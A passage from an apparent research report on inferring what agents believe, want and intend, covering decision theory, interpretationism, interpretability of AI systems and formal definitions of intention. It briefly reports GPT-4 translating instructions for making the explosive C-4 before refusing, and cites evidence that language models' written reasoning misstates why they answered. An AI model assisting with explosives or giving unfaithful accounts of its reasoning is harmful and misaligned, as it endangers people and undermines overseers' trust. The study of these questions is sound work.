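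The last two cases are worse, because Mr Smith's choices satisfy every postulate. The decision theorist gets a precise answer with no warning that it is wrong, and might tell Mrs Smith that her husband is sure she will survive.

Savage replied that the outcomes were badly described, and that "$50 with my wife alive" and "$50 with my wife dead" are different outcomes. But his theory then requires Mr Smith to have preferences about impossible options, such as one that gives him $50 and a living wife even if the operation kills her. In the same correspondence, Savage admitted that "the problem is serious" and said he would live with it until something better came along.

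### Agents who can affect the event, and agents who are unsure of the odds

Jacques Drèze proposed in 1961 that we could recover an agent's beliefs about events that the agent can influence. The influence provides extra equations for recovering those beliefs. Economists call such influence moral hazard and usually treat it as a nuisance, because an archer who has bet on missing may miss on purpose.

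Suppose, with invented numbers, that the archer expects to hit the target 80 per cent of the time when he has bet on hitting it and 10 per cent when he has bet on missing. A rival description would multiply his probabilities of hitting by some number a and his probabilities of missing by b, and divide his utilities to match. The new probabilities still have to add up to one for each bet:

0.8a + 0.2b = 1

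0.1a + 0.9b = 1

The only solution is a = b = 1, so there is no rival description. The trader can't influence the rain, so she has only one equation, 0.5a + 0.5b = 1. It has infinitely many solutions, and a = 4/3 with b = 2/3 gives the description of the other trader.

Baccelli proves a general version, in which the agent needs at least as many independent ways of setting the probabilities as there are states. The proof assumes that influencing the event is no extra burden for the agent, which is doubtful for most archers, and that the worth of money may depend on the state but not on which bet the agent has taken. The result does not apply when the agent cannot influence the event, as with the weather or the operation in the Mr Smith example, which someone else performs.

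The same algebra applies to some agents who have no influence but don't maximise expected utility. In the maxmin model, someone unsure of the odds considers a range of probabilities and judges each option by the worst of them. If she thinks the chance of rain is between 30 and 60 per cent, she uses 30 per cent to judge a bet on rain and 60 per cent to judge a bet against it. The equations are then 0.3a + 0.7b = 1 and 0.6a + 0.4b = 1, and their only solution is again a = b = 1. Baccelli's result shows that the problem is worse for some models of belief than for others and that moral hazard is not the only way to solve it, contrary to what decision theorists had generally thought.

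This success is limited, though, because the range that fits her choices may reflect how much she dislikes uncertainty as well as what she believes. Someone who thinks the chance is about 45 per cent but hates betting on unclear odds might choose the same way. The result also does not help with an agent who has precise probabilities and maximises expected utility, as many theorists think a rational person should.

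Another approach, from Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, is to ask Mr Smith about imaginary lotteries with stated probabilities, such as an even chance of "$100 and she has survived" or "$0 and she has died". His answers don't depend on his own beliefs, so we can infer his utilities from them and divide these out of his real bets. But nobody can offer him such a lottery. In 2015 Baccelli concluded that a complete solution has to go beyond observable choices in a way like this, at least for someone who can't affect the event.

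### The proxy method

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, uses only real choices but adds a second event for the agent to bet on. In the main example, a man paralysed by Guillain-Barré syndrome may recover within a year. His wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If money were worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, she would be giving him a 90 per cent chance of recovery, since 0.9 × 10,000 = 0.1 × 90,000. But she may value money far more if he is well enough to enjoy it with her.

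Paying her for an accurate forecast doesn't solve this problem. The usual payment rule deducts more the further her forecast is from what happens, so choosing a forecast amounts to choosing a bet, and her forecast will be biased towards the outcome in which she values money more.

Now suppose that he is entered in a drug trial without knowing it, and that his wife knows he has a 50 per cent chance of getting the drug rather than a placebo. Tsakas asks her how likely it is that he had the drug, first if he recovers and then if he stays paralysed. She is paid for her first answer only if he recovers, and for her second only if he doesn't. Once his health is settled, she has no reason to care which treatment he had. Within each outcome, a dollar is therefore worth the same to her whether he had the drug or the placebo, so she does best by answering honestly.

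Suppose she answers 80 per cent and 40 per cent. If r is the probability she gives to his recovering in the trial, these answers have to average out to the known 50 per cent:

0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5

so r = 0.25. This gives her probability for each combination:

| | He recovers | He stays paralysed |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Placebo | 0.05 | 0.45 |

The placebo shouldn't affect his chances, so her belief about his recovery without the trial is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.45), or 10 per cent. Her choice about the insurance had suggested 90 per cent. Together, the two figures imply that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. The numbers are invented, and 81 is extreme, but the example shows how far off the usual assumption could be.

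The method works because it fixes how likely she thought the second event was, which is where the two traders differed when they saw the cloud. We couldn't have learned this from bets on the cloud, because rain and clouds go together and the worth of money would have distorted those bets too. Tsakas chooses an event whose probability the wife already knows.

We cannot test three remaining assumptions from any choice she makes: that she cares about the treatment only for its effect on his health, that she thinks the placebo makes no difference, and that she accepts the figure of 50 per cent. If she privately suspected the doctors of favouring her husband and put his chance of getting the drug at 60 per cent, the same two answers would mean that she gave him a 25 per cent chance of recovery on the placebo. We can check only that her two answers differ, as they must for the equation to have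 a unique solution.

Tsakas compares this to instrumental variables in econometrics, where researchers replace an assumption that is hard to defend with one that is easier to defend. If the drug has side effects that the wife would worry about, the researcher can instead use a harmless gene that half of all men carry, or mix doctors' forecasts with random ones and ask how likely it is that a particular forecast was real. This seems an improvement, but an observer who only watches people usually can't arrange any of it.

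Tsakas assumes that the wife has an actual belief, which the method is meant to measure. On an older view in economics, her "belief" is just the probability that appears in the best model of her choices. The mathematics is the same either way, so we need philosophy to decide between them.

### Interpreting someone from scratch

W. V. Quine raised the question for language in 1960. In his best-known example, a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at a part of one. The linguist can keep either translation by adjusting the translations of other words. Quine concluded that rival translations could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that there would then be no fact about which was right.

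Donald Davidson extended the problem to beliefs in the 1970s and called it radical interpretation. If a man says "it's raining" under a clear sky, he may have a false belief, or he may mean something else by the words. What he says depends on both belief and meaning, much as a bet depends on both probability and utility, so an interpreter has to work out belief and meaning at the same time.

Davidson's interpreter does this with two constraints. Rationality requires the person's beliefs and desires to make sense of what they do, and charity requires the interpreter to assume that the person is right about most things. The first trader, for example, has just read a forecast giving a 50 per cent chance of rain. She is perfectly rational under both descriptions, so the interpreter can't use rationality to choose between them. Charity gives the interpreter a reason to prefer the description on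 which she believes the forecast and needs money more when it rains.

Interpreting people charitably can also hide their biases. Supporters of a political candidate tend to give that candidate better odds than opponents do, and psychologists often explain this as wishful thinking. Tsakas notes that part of the difference could come from supporters valuing money more if their side wins. An interpreter who always preferred this charitable explanation would never discover wishful thinking, even if it were common.

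David Lewis set out another version in 1974, which Chalmers (2025) quotes at length in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. We start with complete knowledge of a man called Karl as a physical system, but no knowledge of what he believes, desires or means, and have to "solve for the rest". Unlike Davidson's interpreter, who has only Karl's behaviour to go on, Lewis's also knows everything that happens in Karl's brain.

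As the background section describes, Daniel Dennett holds that something has beliefs if we can successfully predict its behaviour by treating it as having them. Philosophers call views like Davidson's and Dennett's interpretationism. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define it roughly as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational.

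One objection is that thermometers might meet this condition too. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, interpretationists such as Dennett answer that attributing beliefs and desires to a thing has to explain its behaviour better than treating it as a physical system or an artefact would. We can explain a thermometer's behaviour well by the expansion of mercury.

### "We cannot know which" and "there is no fact which"

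Suppose two accounts of what someone believes and wants both fit the evidence we have. If the facts that determine what the person believes and wants fit only one account, that account is right, and more evidence could help us identify it. If those facts fit both accounts equally well, there is no right answer for more evidence to reveal.

So whether we are ignorant of a fact or there is no fact to know depends on what makes attributions of belief true, and philosophers disagree about that. Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's beliefs "is all there is to learn". If two accounts of a person's beliefs fit everything the person would say or do in any circumstances, and satisfy charity and rationality equally well, then on his view no further fact could make one true and the other false. Davidson and Dennett both accept that it is sometimes indeterminate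 exactly what someone believes or wants.

I use "realist" for someone who thinks that beliefs and desires are states of a person that cause behaviour, and that an interpreter may get them wrong even with complete behavioural evidence. Many realists are representationalists, who hold that having a belief depends on what is inside the believer's head. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote an estimate that representationalism is probably the majority view among philosophers of mind.

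A proof that two hypotheses are observationally equivalent can't settle this dispute, because it covers only a given kind of data. The traders make identical bets on the weather, but they might give different answers if we asked them about the forecast, or respond differently to a well-chosen proxy, and an interpretationist would count all of that as evidence. So even on Davidson's view, their identical bets don't imply that there is no fact about what each of them believes.

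Armstrong and Mindermann's no-free-lunch theorem is a harder case, because it covers everything the agent would ever do or say. On the reversed account, the man who walks to his café every morning hates the café and always does what he likes least. A realist considers this a bizarre but possible state of mind, which we reject by relying on an assumption that might be false. An interpretationist considers it simply a bad interpretation. On this view, part of what it is to have beliefs and desires is that they make sense of what one does, so an account that makes every step a mistake doesn't describe a state of mind the man could have.

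Interpretationism doesn't rule out all the rival accounts so easily. On another of Armstrong and Mindermann's accounts, the man wants each step of the walk for its own sake, which makes him rational too, if odd. An interpretationist can prefer the ordinary account because it is simpler or closer to how we understand other people, but unless these criteria can be defended, there is no fact about whether he wants coffee.

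### Looking inside the agent

Facts about a brain or a program could settle some of these cases. Suppose the first trader were a program that stored 0.5 as the probability of rain, raised that number when the forecast got worse, and used it to decide whether to pack an umbrella. Suppose it also stored, separately, that money is worth twice as much in the rain. It would then be unreasonable to insist that the program really gives rain a probability of 2/3.

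A different program might store only the products, 1 for a pound in the rain and 0.5 for a pound in the dry. It would make the same bets, but no part of it would correspond to a probability alone or a utility alone. Even a realist might say there is no fact about which trader it is. Whether internal facts help depends on how the agent works, as it did for the agents whose reward Armstrong hoped to read from their code.

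Chalmers proposes to treat this as a research programme for AI. Davidson starts from behaviour and Lewis from physics, but Chalmers starts from computational facts. For a neural network, these include its structure, its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets), its activity, its inputs and outputs, and its history. The task is to use these facts and the relevant facts about the environment to work out the system's propositional attitudes, such as its beliefs, desires and intentions. Lewis admitted that nobody could do this for Karl, but it is a practical project for AI systems because researchers can know nearly all the computational facts about them.

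The aim is a "thought log", a running list of what a system believes and wants. In Chalmers's illustration, a chess program has the goal of winning, judges with 0.8 confidence that a certain queen move will win, adopts the goal of making that move, and makes it. Such a log is close to a log of intentions in this report's sense, because it records the means as well as the goal.

To write such a log, we need principles that link mechanisms to attitudes, and Chalmers discusses two kinds. According to information principles, a state represents whatever it reliably correlates with, so cells in the visual system that respond to edges represent edges. According to use principles, what a state represents depends on what it leads the system to do. Information principles work well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. Use principles handle abstract ideas better but often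 leave several interpretations open, so many theories combine the two.

An experiment with the board game Othello illustrates both. Researchers trained a network to play, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity. The probes succeeded, which shows that the activity contained this information. The researchers then changed the activity that corresponded to a black piece on one square so that it corresponded to a white one, and the network's moves shifted toward those that suited a white piece there. This is much better evidence that the network has something like a belief about the board than either its moves or the probes' success would be alone.

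Probes are less useful for identifying a system's goals than its beliefs, and a theory of intention needs both. To train a probe, researchers need to know the right answers in advance. They can check where the pieces are on an Othello board, but they have no such independent record of a system's goals. Chalmers makes this point about several of the methods available when his paper appeared in January 2025.

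Internal facts may not be enough to determine even what someone believes. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its seas is a substance other than H₂O. Someone there could match one of us in every relevant internal respect yet have beliefs about that liquid rather than about water. If Putnam is right, the environment partly determines what a belief is about, as well as helping an observer to infer it. Chalmers suggests either including the environment among the facts we start from or logging only the part of a belief's content that is the same on both planets.

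### Whether the log would have only one correct version

A conference abstract, *Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?* (2026), objects that this repeats Quine's problem inside the machine. If a system's attitudes are whichever ones best rationalise its behaviour and internal organisation, several incompatible sets of attitudes may do so equally well. There would then be no unique sequence of thoughts to log, and the log's contents would depend on choices the interpreter made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either give up interpretationism or justify constraints strict enough to leave a single interpretation.

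This is right about the need for constraints. Knowing every weight in a network doesn't tell us what any of them has to do with wanting something, just as a complete map of the trader's neurons wouldn't tell us the trader's probabilities. But the abstract gives no example of two incompatible logs that fit one system equally well. Its argument also applies most directly to theories that rely on rationality, and Chalmers can appeal to information and causal role too. In the Othello network, for instance, anyone who proposed swapping the black and white pieces would have to explain why the probes and the altered moves both supported the original assignment.

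Some evidence suggests that a system's internal facts can fit rival descriptions. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports experiments on simple trained neural networks. The experimenters used the field's usual strict causal tests to look for the algorithm each network was running. They found many different parts of a network that each seemed to account perfectly for its behaviour, and several valid interpretations of what any one part computed.

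These interpretations concerned algorithms rather than beliefs, and larger systems with richer behaviour might leave fewer options open. The result still matters for Chalmers's project because we can't always take "the algorithm the system is running" as given. The weights and activity are fixed, but inferring an algorithm from them may require its own assumptions, before anyone tries to infer beliefs and desires.

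### Whether AI systems have beliefs and desires at all

How easily an AI system counts as having beliefs and desires depends on the theory. Interpretationism requires only the right behaviour. Lederman and Mahowald argue that, if interpretationism is true, language models' apparent ability to refer to things with new names is direct evidence that they have beliefs, desires and intentions. Anyone who accepts this argument and thinks interpretationism might be true should become more confident that the models have them.

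Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, also look inside the models, and argue that they satisfy key conditions of informational, causal and other theories of representation. Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, is more cautious and distinguishes between a model and the systems built around it. A bare language model models how words are distributed in human language, and does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system, such as a chatbot. Shanahan thinks that belief is closely connected to behaviour, and that speaking of belief becomes more appropriate as these systems become more sophisticated.

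Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini focus on language agents, which combine a language model with stored memories, goals and plans. In a simulated town called Smallville, one such agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what they would like to do, and used their suggestions. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning its goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that almost every theory they consider would count agents like this as having beliefs and desires. The main exceptions are theories that require a capacity for conscious experience, such as the theory that wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen.

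The agent's goal was also stored as an English sentence in its files, but a stored sentence counts as a desire only if it guides what the agent does, so the thought log is not trivial. Chalmers cites evidence that the reasoning language models write out often misstates why they gave an answer, so a sentence in the files could likewise differ from what drives the agent. In Smallville, the programmers made the stored goal feed into each day's plan, and the agent's behaviour fitted it. The sentence, the mechanism and the behaviour were all evidence of the same desire. An observer usually has less evidence than this about a person's desires.

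## Telling an intended effect from a foreseen side effect

An observer can know what an agent did and which effects the agent expected without knowing which of those effects the agent intended. For example, someone who drives to the shops knows the car will pollute the air, but doesn't drive in order to pollute it.

Philosophers usually discuss the problem with an example from war. Michael Bratman's 1987 version, which Di Nucci quotes in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, has two pilots who both want to weaken the enemy. Terror Bomber plans to bomb a school because killing the children will terrorise the population. Strategic Bomber plans to bomb a munitions plant. He knows the school is next to it and the children will die, but after much worry he decides that the benefit of destroying the plant outweighs this harm. Both pilots drop the same bombs and expect the same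 deaths, but Terror Bomber intends the deaths as a means to victory, while Strategic Bomber only foresees them.

According to the doctrine of double effect, this difference can make Strategic Bomber's raid permissible and Terror Bomber's impermissible. Di Nucci doubts the doctrine and reports finding no experimental evidence that people see a moral difference between the two raids. In the passage reproduced in Information Philosopher's *Double Effect*, Bratman was interested in the commonsense psychology behind the distinction. An observer can ask what each pilot intends without deciding whether that intention matters morally.

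### Three marks of an intended effect

According to Bratman, an agent who intends an effect then reasons about how to achieve it, rules out plans that conflict with it, and directs their efforts toward it.

Terror Bomber has to work out how to kill the children, for example by finding out when they will be in class, while Strategic Bomber does not. This difference is visible only during planning, and only to someone who can follow the planning.

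Suppose each pilot also considers a decoy attack that would lead Enemy to evacuate the school. Terror Bomber has to reject it or give up his original plan, while Strategic Bomber can go ahead with it and will probably be relieved. This difference shows only if such an option comes up.

Now suppose the children move to a building across town on the morning of the raid. Terror Bomber will change course to follow them, but Strategic Bomber won't. If the children stay where they are, the two pilots fly the same route.

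The pilots would also judge the raid differently afterwards. According to *Intention, Foresight and Responsibility*, an action at least partly fails if an intended effect doesn't occur, whereas the absence of a side effect is irrelevant to its success. If every child survived, Terror Bomber would have a reason to try again. But an observer can use this test only when the expected effect doesn't occur.

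Evidence that a pilot thought hard about the deaths doesn't show that he intended them. On Bratman's view, Strategic Bomber chooses the whole package, deaths included, but intends only part of it. Bratman attributes this to personal policies, such as one against harming children, that would conflict with intending the deaths. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, objects that someone without such a policy would have no reason to leave the side effect out of the intention.

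Rozeboom proposes instead that people attach an end to each option while they are still considering it. In one example, a woman is deciding whether to ask her supervisor for a day off to watch her son march in a parade. She notices that asking would also distract the supervisor from her colleagues' poor work. She might welcome that effect, but it isn't the end she has attached to asking. An effect can therefore be foreseen and wanted without being intended, so an observer who knows all her beliefs and desires may still have to find out which end she had in mind.

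### Removing an outcome

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a Bayesian model that separates intended outcomes from side effects. The model represents a decision as a diagram of choices, their consequences and the value of each consequence to the agent. It finds the agent's best plan, then checks whether removing consequences from the diagram changes that plan. In the model, the agent intends the smallest set of consequences whose removal would change the plan.

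In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and Hank can throw a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. If we remove the person on the side track, Hank still throws the switch, so the person's death is a side effect. If we remove the five, he doesn't throw it, because the model assigns a small negative utility to every throw. He therefore intends to save them.

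The answer changes if the side track loops back towards the five and only the man's body can stop the trolley. Hank now needs the trolley to hit the man, so he intends the collision, but he doesn't need the man to die, so the model still treats the death as unintended.

The model also covers plans with more than one step. Suppose one person is on the main track and five are on the side track, but a second switch can divert the trolley again, onto an empty track. Throwing the first switch looks terrible on its own because it sends the trolley towards five people, but the model infers that someone who throws it also intends to throw the second.

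An observer usually doesn't know what Hank values, so the model needs a prior. It gives a 10 per cent chance that Hank wants as many people as possible to die. Otherwise, there is a 5 per cent chance for each track, independently, that he wants the people on it dead. The model also allows for noise in how Hank values each group. If that noise follows an exponential distribution, a Hank who wants everyone to live throws the switch with a probability equal to the main track's share of the people. These values imply the following posteriors when everyone is a stranger to him:

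| People on main track | People on side track | Chance that a well-meaning Hank throws the switch | Probability that he wanted those on the side track dead, given that he threw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.49 |

Before Hank acts, the probability that he wants the people on the side track dead is about 0.15. If he saves five people and one dies as a result, that probability falls slightly. If he kills five to save one, it rises to about 0.5, because a well-meaning person would rarely do that.

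Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with the judgements of 100 people. Participants read about cases with 11 different combinations of one, two or five strangers, or Hank's brother, on the two tracks. They said whether Hank threw the switch "in order to kill" those on the side track, whether he did so in order to save those on the main track, and whether throwing it was morally permissible. They also rated whether he believed that all lives should count equally or that only loved ones should be valued. In the model, there was a 55 per cent chance that Hank favoured loved ones, in which case his brother counted as much as 30 strangers.

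The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with people's average answers, and a version with three adjustable parameters reached 0.95. In every set-up, people were more likely to infer that Hank acted to save than to kill. They most often inferred an intention to kill when throwing the switch killed at least as many people as it saved, or when the brother was on the side track.

Intention also affected judgements of permissibility. In the best model, the inferred intention had a weight of 0.8 and the number of lives saved or lost had a weight of 0.2. Kleiman-Weiner, in *Précis for "Computational Foundations of Human Social Intelligence"*, suggests that people's moral judgements may be graded partly because people are unsure what the agent intended. The effect also occurs outside trolley problems. In an example from Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018), someone raises a hand and hits a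 person who has just stood up. People may blame the one who raised her hand more if she meant to hit the person than if she was only trying to answer a question.

The 0.97 doesn't test the difference between the two bombers, though, because all 11 set-ups used the plain side track, where the deaths do nothing to save anyone. Hank could intend those deaths only if he wanted them for their own sake, and Terror Bomber may not want deaths for their own sake. The looped track is closer to his case. For that track, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that people consider throwing the switch less permissible than on the plain track, which fits the model but is a much weaker test. They collected no judgements about the track with two switches.

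### Holding an outcome fixed

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, replaced removal with a slightly different test. They ask whether the agent would still prefer the action if the outcome were going to happen anyway. An agent who does a intends to affect a set of outcomes O if O belongs to some set O′ for which

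EU(a) ≤ max over a′ of EU(a′, with O′ as it would be under a)

and no smaller part of O′ also satisfies the inequality. EU is the agent's expected utility, and a′ ranges over the alternatives we choose to compare with a.

The definition uses sets because an agent may have several sufficient reasons. In one of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, Louis plants a bomb because he wants both Rufus and Sibella dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella, and vice versa. He stops having a reason to plant it only if both would certainly die without it. The definition requires the smallest such set, which excludes bystanders whose deaths he doesn't care about.

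To apply the definition to the bombers, suppose that both pilots value weakening Enemy at 10, the children's deaths at −4, and the effort and danger of the raid at −1. The raid is then worth 5 to each of them, and staying at home is worth 0. Strategic Bomber believes that only the loss of the plant would weaken Enemy, while Terror Bomber believes that only the children's deaths would. An effect passes the test if staying at home would be worth at least 5 were that effect certain to happen anyway.

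| What would happen even without the raid | Value of staying at home for Strategic Bomber | Value of staying at home for Terror Bomber |
|---|---|---|
| Neither effect | 0 | 0 |
| The plant is destroyed | 10 | 0 |
| The children die | −4 | 6 |
| Both | 6 | 6 |

Strategic Bomber would stay at home if someone else were going to destroy the plant, so he intends its destruction. He would still fly if the children were going to die anyway. Fixing both effects would also keep him at home, but fixing the plant's destruction alone is enough, so the children's deaths aren't in the smallest set. The results are reversed for Terror Bomber, who intends the deaths even though he assigns them a disutility of 4.

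Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that an agent intends a particular result only if the agent considers it possible and values it at least as highly as the other possible results. Without these conditions, a surgeon whose patient dies in a risky operation would count as having intended the death, since the surgeon did intend to affect whether the patient lived.

The answers depend on how we describe the case. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that on the looped track, Hank intends the man's death if the model has a single variable for the collision and the death, but not if it has a separate variable for each. Similarly, the children's deaths become a side effect for Terror Bomber if we add a variable for the destruction of the school and assume that the sight of the ruins terrorises people whether or not the children are dead. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner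 suggest using a single variable when the agent can't imagine one event without the other, but that requires knowing how the agent thinks.

Which effects count as intended also depends on the alternatives we consider. In another of their examples, a philanthropist can fund five schools and four clinics, two schools and five clinics, or nothing. He values each school and clinic equally and chooses the first programme. If we compare this choice with both alternatives, the definition implies that he intends to support only the schools. If we compare it only with doing nothing, the definition implies that he intends to support the schools and the clinics.

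### Two pilots with the same beliefs

The calculation above assumed that the pilots disagree about what would weaken Enemy. Di Nucci points out that Bratman's story doesn't specify whether they do. If both pilots are rational, their beliefs could combine in four ways. In one, both pilots believe that destroying the plant and killing the children would each weaken Enemy.

Suppose each pilot thinks either effect alone would be enough. Staying at home would then be worth 10 if the plant were going to be destroyed anyway, and 6 if the children were going to die anyway. Both effects pass the test for both pilots, so the definition implies that Strategic Bomber intends the children's deaths. The definition must give the same result for both pilots because it uses only their beliefs and values, which are now the same.

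Di Nucci asks where a difference in intention could come from in this case. Bratman could answer that the pilots have settled on different plans. Those plans could still lead them to act differently if the children move, at least until they reconsider. The formal definition does not represent this difference. Di Nucci instead concludes that Terror Bomber is morally worse because he chose to kill children when he believed that destroying the plant would work just as well.

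If the pilots' beliefs differ, Strategic Bomber might have set out to kill the children had he thought killing them would help. Di Nucci takes this as a problem for the claim that the pilots differ morally, but it doesn't show that Strategic Bomber intends the deaths now. To test his present intention, we have to hold fixed his beliefs about what would weaken Enemy and change only which effects will happen anyway.

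### From values to behaviour

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, find a fault in the requirement that the intended result be the best one possible. They imagine a program that recommends videos and gets a reward whenever the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. If this is the best result for the program, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the program intends it, although the program can't make anyone fall asleep. The definition also implies that the program doesn't intend the ordinary viewing that its recommendations cause.

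Ward and colleagues therefore hold an outcome fixed only in the circumstances where this is needed to remove the agent's reason for acting. They prove that, under this definition, an agent can intend an outcome only if its decision is a cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. The bombers' effects are certain, so the new definition gives the same results for them as the table. The definition covers only what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent, a broader legal notion, also includes side effects that the agent was almost certain would occur, such as the deaths that Strategic Bomber foresees.

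Ward and colleagues also give a definition that doesn't require knowing the agent's values. Under this definition, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would change what the agent does, and the same restriction to the smallest set applies. They prove that this definition agrees with their first one if the agent chooses the best policy after every possible change to its environment and prefers its original policy to the alternative only when the original is strictly better.

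One example is a program trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of it, the program ignored the coin and kept going to the end. So getting the coin was not, by itself, its reason for going there. A program trained with coins in many places did change its route.

The test gives a less clear result when the change alters more than the outcome. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When they added that the user already knew how to make C-4, it refused. The definition, read literally, implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the added sentence named C-4, or that this sentence may have changed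 how it weighed helpfulness against harm. Telling a pilot that the children will die anyway could also change how he feels about the war.

Commitment to a plan is another difficulty. Most of the students in Cheng and colleagues' restaurant experiment kept to their first choice after the other restaurant became nearer. If they only wanted a meal in as few steps as possible, they weren't choosing the best policy after every change, so the proof doesn't cover them. Ward and colleagues say their definition captures commitment because the agent chooses a whole policy at once, but this is a weaker kind of commitment than Bratman's, in which an intention resists reconsideration.

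### What one raid reveals

These definitions replace a vague question about a pilot's mind with a more precise one about what he would do if an effect were going to happen whatever he did, or couldn't happen at all. An observer who could arrange those circumstances could often find out what he intends, but one who sees only the raid has to guess.

With the values above and softmax choice with β = 1, each pilot flies with probability 0.99. An observer who starts with even odds will therefore stay at even odds however many such raids she watches, as with the outcome-seeker and the left-goer in a single environment.

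A single act can be informative if the pilot passed up an option that would have separated the effects. Suppose he could have bombed at night, when the school is empty. For Strategic Bomber, a night raid is worth 10 − 1 = 9, so he chooses the day raid about 2 per cent of the time. For Terror Bomber, the night raid is worth −1, so he chooses the day raid 99 per cent of the time. Terror Bomber is therefore about 55 times as likely as Strategic Bomber to choose the day raid.

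That figure assumes that bombing is as accurate at night as by day. If Strategic Bomber thinks he would have only half the chance of hitting the plant in the dark, a night raid is worth 5 − 1 = 4 to him, and he chooses the day raid 73 per cent of the time. Terror Bomber is then only 1.4 times as likely as Strategic Bomber to choose the day raid, so an observer can't infer much about the pilot's intention from the time of the attack without knowing how accurately he thinks he can bomb at night.

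## Tests against known causes and field data

Researchers can mark an inference right or wrong when they know the agent's goal. They can program a goal into a simulated agent, or tell people what to aim for and record what they do. Nobody can look up what Strategic Bomber really intended. In the maze and food-truck experiments, researchers could only compare a model's answers with those of human observers, who may share its mistakes.

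Tests against known causes are easier than they sound. If researchers simulate agents with softmax choice and then infer their goals with a model that also assumes softmax choice, success shows only that the behaviour was informative enough for an observer who already had the right planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about unknown planners still applies, so a method that recovers the goal must rely on an assumption or another kind of data.

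### Choosing from a known list

In the simplest case, the intention is one of a few on a list, and the program has been trained on labelled examples of each. Shi, Bürkner and Bulling (2024), in *Inferring Human Intentions from Predicted Action Probabilities*, trained a separate neural network for each intention to predict the next action. A Bayesian model then compared how well each network's predictions fitted a new series of actions.

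One set of data came from a simulated home, where a character was filling the fridge, loading the dishwasher or reading a book. Shi and colleagues divided the recordings among 92 artificial users. The true intention got the highest probability for most users, but sometimes by a small margin. In one fridge case it got 0.43, against 0.39 for the dishwasher, and in two reading cases the fridge got a slightly higher probability than reading. The other data came from 16 people who formatted text according to seven set rules, such as making the title bold. After training on data from 11 of them, the method identified every rule correctly for the other five. The true intention often had a clear lead after a fifth of the actions, though with a lot of uncertainty.

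Some of the uncertainty probably arises because the model allows each action to come from a different intention and estimates what share of the actions comes from each. Suppose there are two possible intentions, and 20 actions in a row are each 1.2 times as likely if the person is filling the fridge as under the other intention. If the person has one intention throughout, even prior odds become 38 to 1 in favour of filling the fridge, a probability of 97 per cent. A model like Shi and colleagues' would give that intention an average share of only about 75 per cent.

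The networks here rely mostly on the labelled examples. They learned from recordings what people do, and had no planner to predict what someone with a new intention would do.

### Inferring goals and biases together

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, 2016) studies agents who plan badly. These agents can have false beliefs or be time-inconsistent, or both. Time-inconsistent agents change their minds merely because a temptation has come closer.

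Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man values a doughnut at 6 and a meal at a vegetarian café at 10, and divides each value by one plus the number of minutes he has to wait. This is a form of hyperbolic discounting. The café is five minutes away, so the meal is worth 10/6, or 1.67, when he sets out. One doughnut shop is three minutes away in the other direction, so its doughnuts are worth 6/4, or 1.5. A second branch is on the way to the café, four minutes from home, and its doughnuts are worth 6/5, or 1.2. He therefore sets out for the café. When he reaches the second branch, a doughnut is worth 6 and the meal, still a minute away, is worth 10/2, or 5, so he buys the doughnut.

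An observer who assumes consistent planning has trouble explaining why the man chose the farther doughnut shop. If he wanted a doughnut, he would have gone to the nearer branch, and if he preferred the café, he would have walked on. Perhaps he gave in to temptation or didn't know about the nearer branch. The model of Evans and colleagues infers such biases and false beliefs along with preferences. In their experiment, people who saw the same choices as the model also explained them as systematic departures from optimal behaviour.

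That experiment tests agreement with human judgement, so it is weaker evidence of recovery than a count of correct answers would be. The model also relies on a short list of biases with exact formulas. If the man had stopped at the second branch because a friend waved to him from inside, the model could only have returned the closest explanation on its list.

Rohin Shah and colleagues asked whether a program could learn the bias from data instead. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), they simulated agents with known biases and trained a neural network to approximate the agents' planner. They tested two versions of the method, each with a way around the theorem. One first saw agents pursuing known rewards, from which it could learn how they planned. The other had no such examples and began by assuming that the agents were close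 to optimal.

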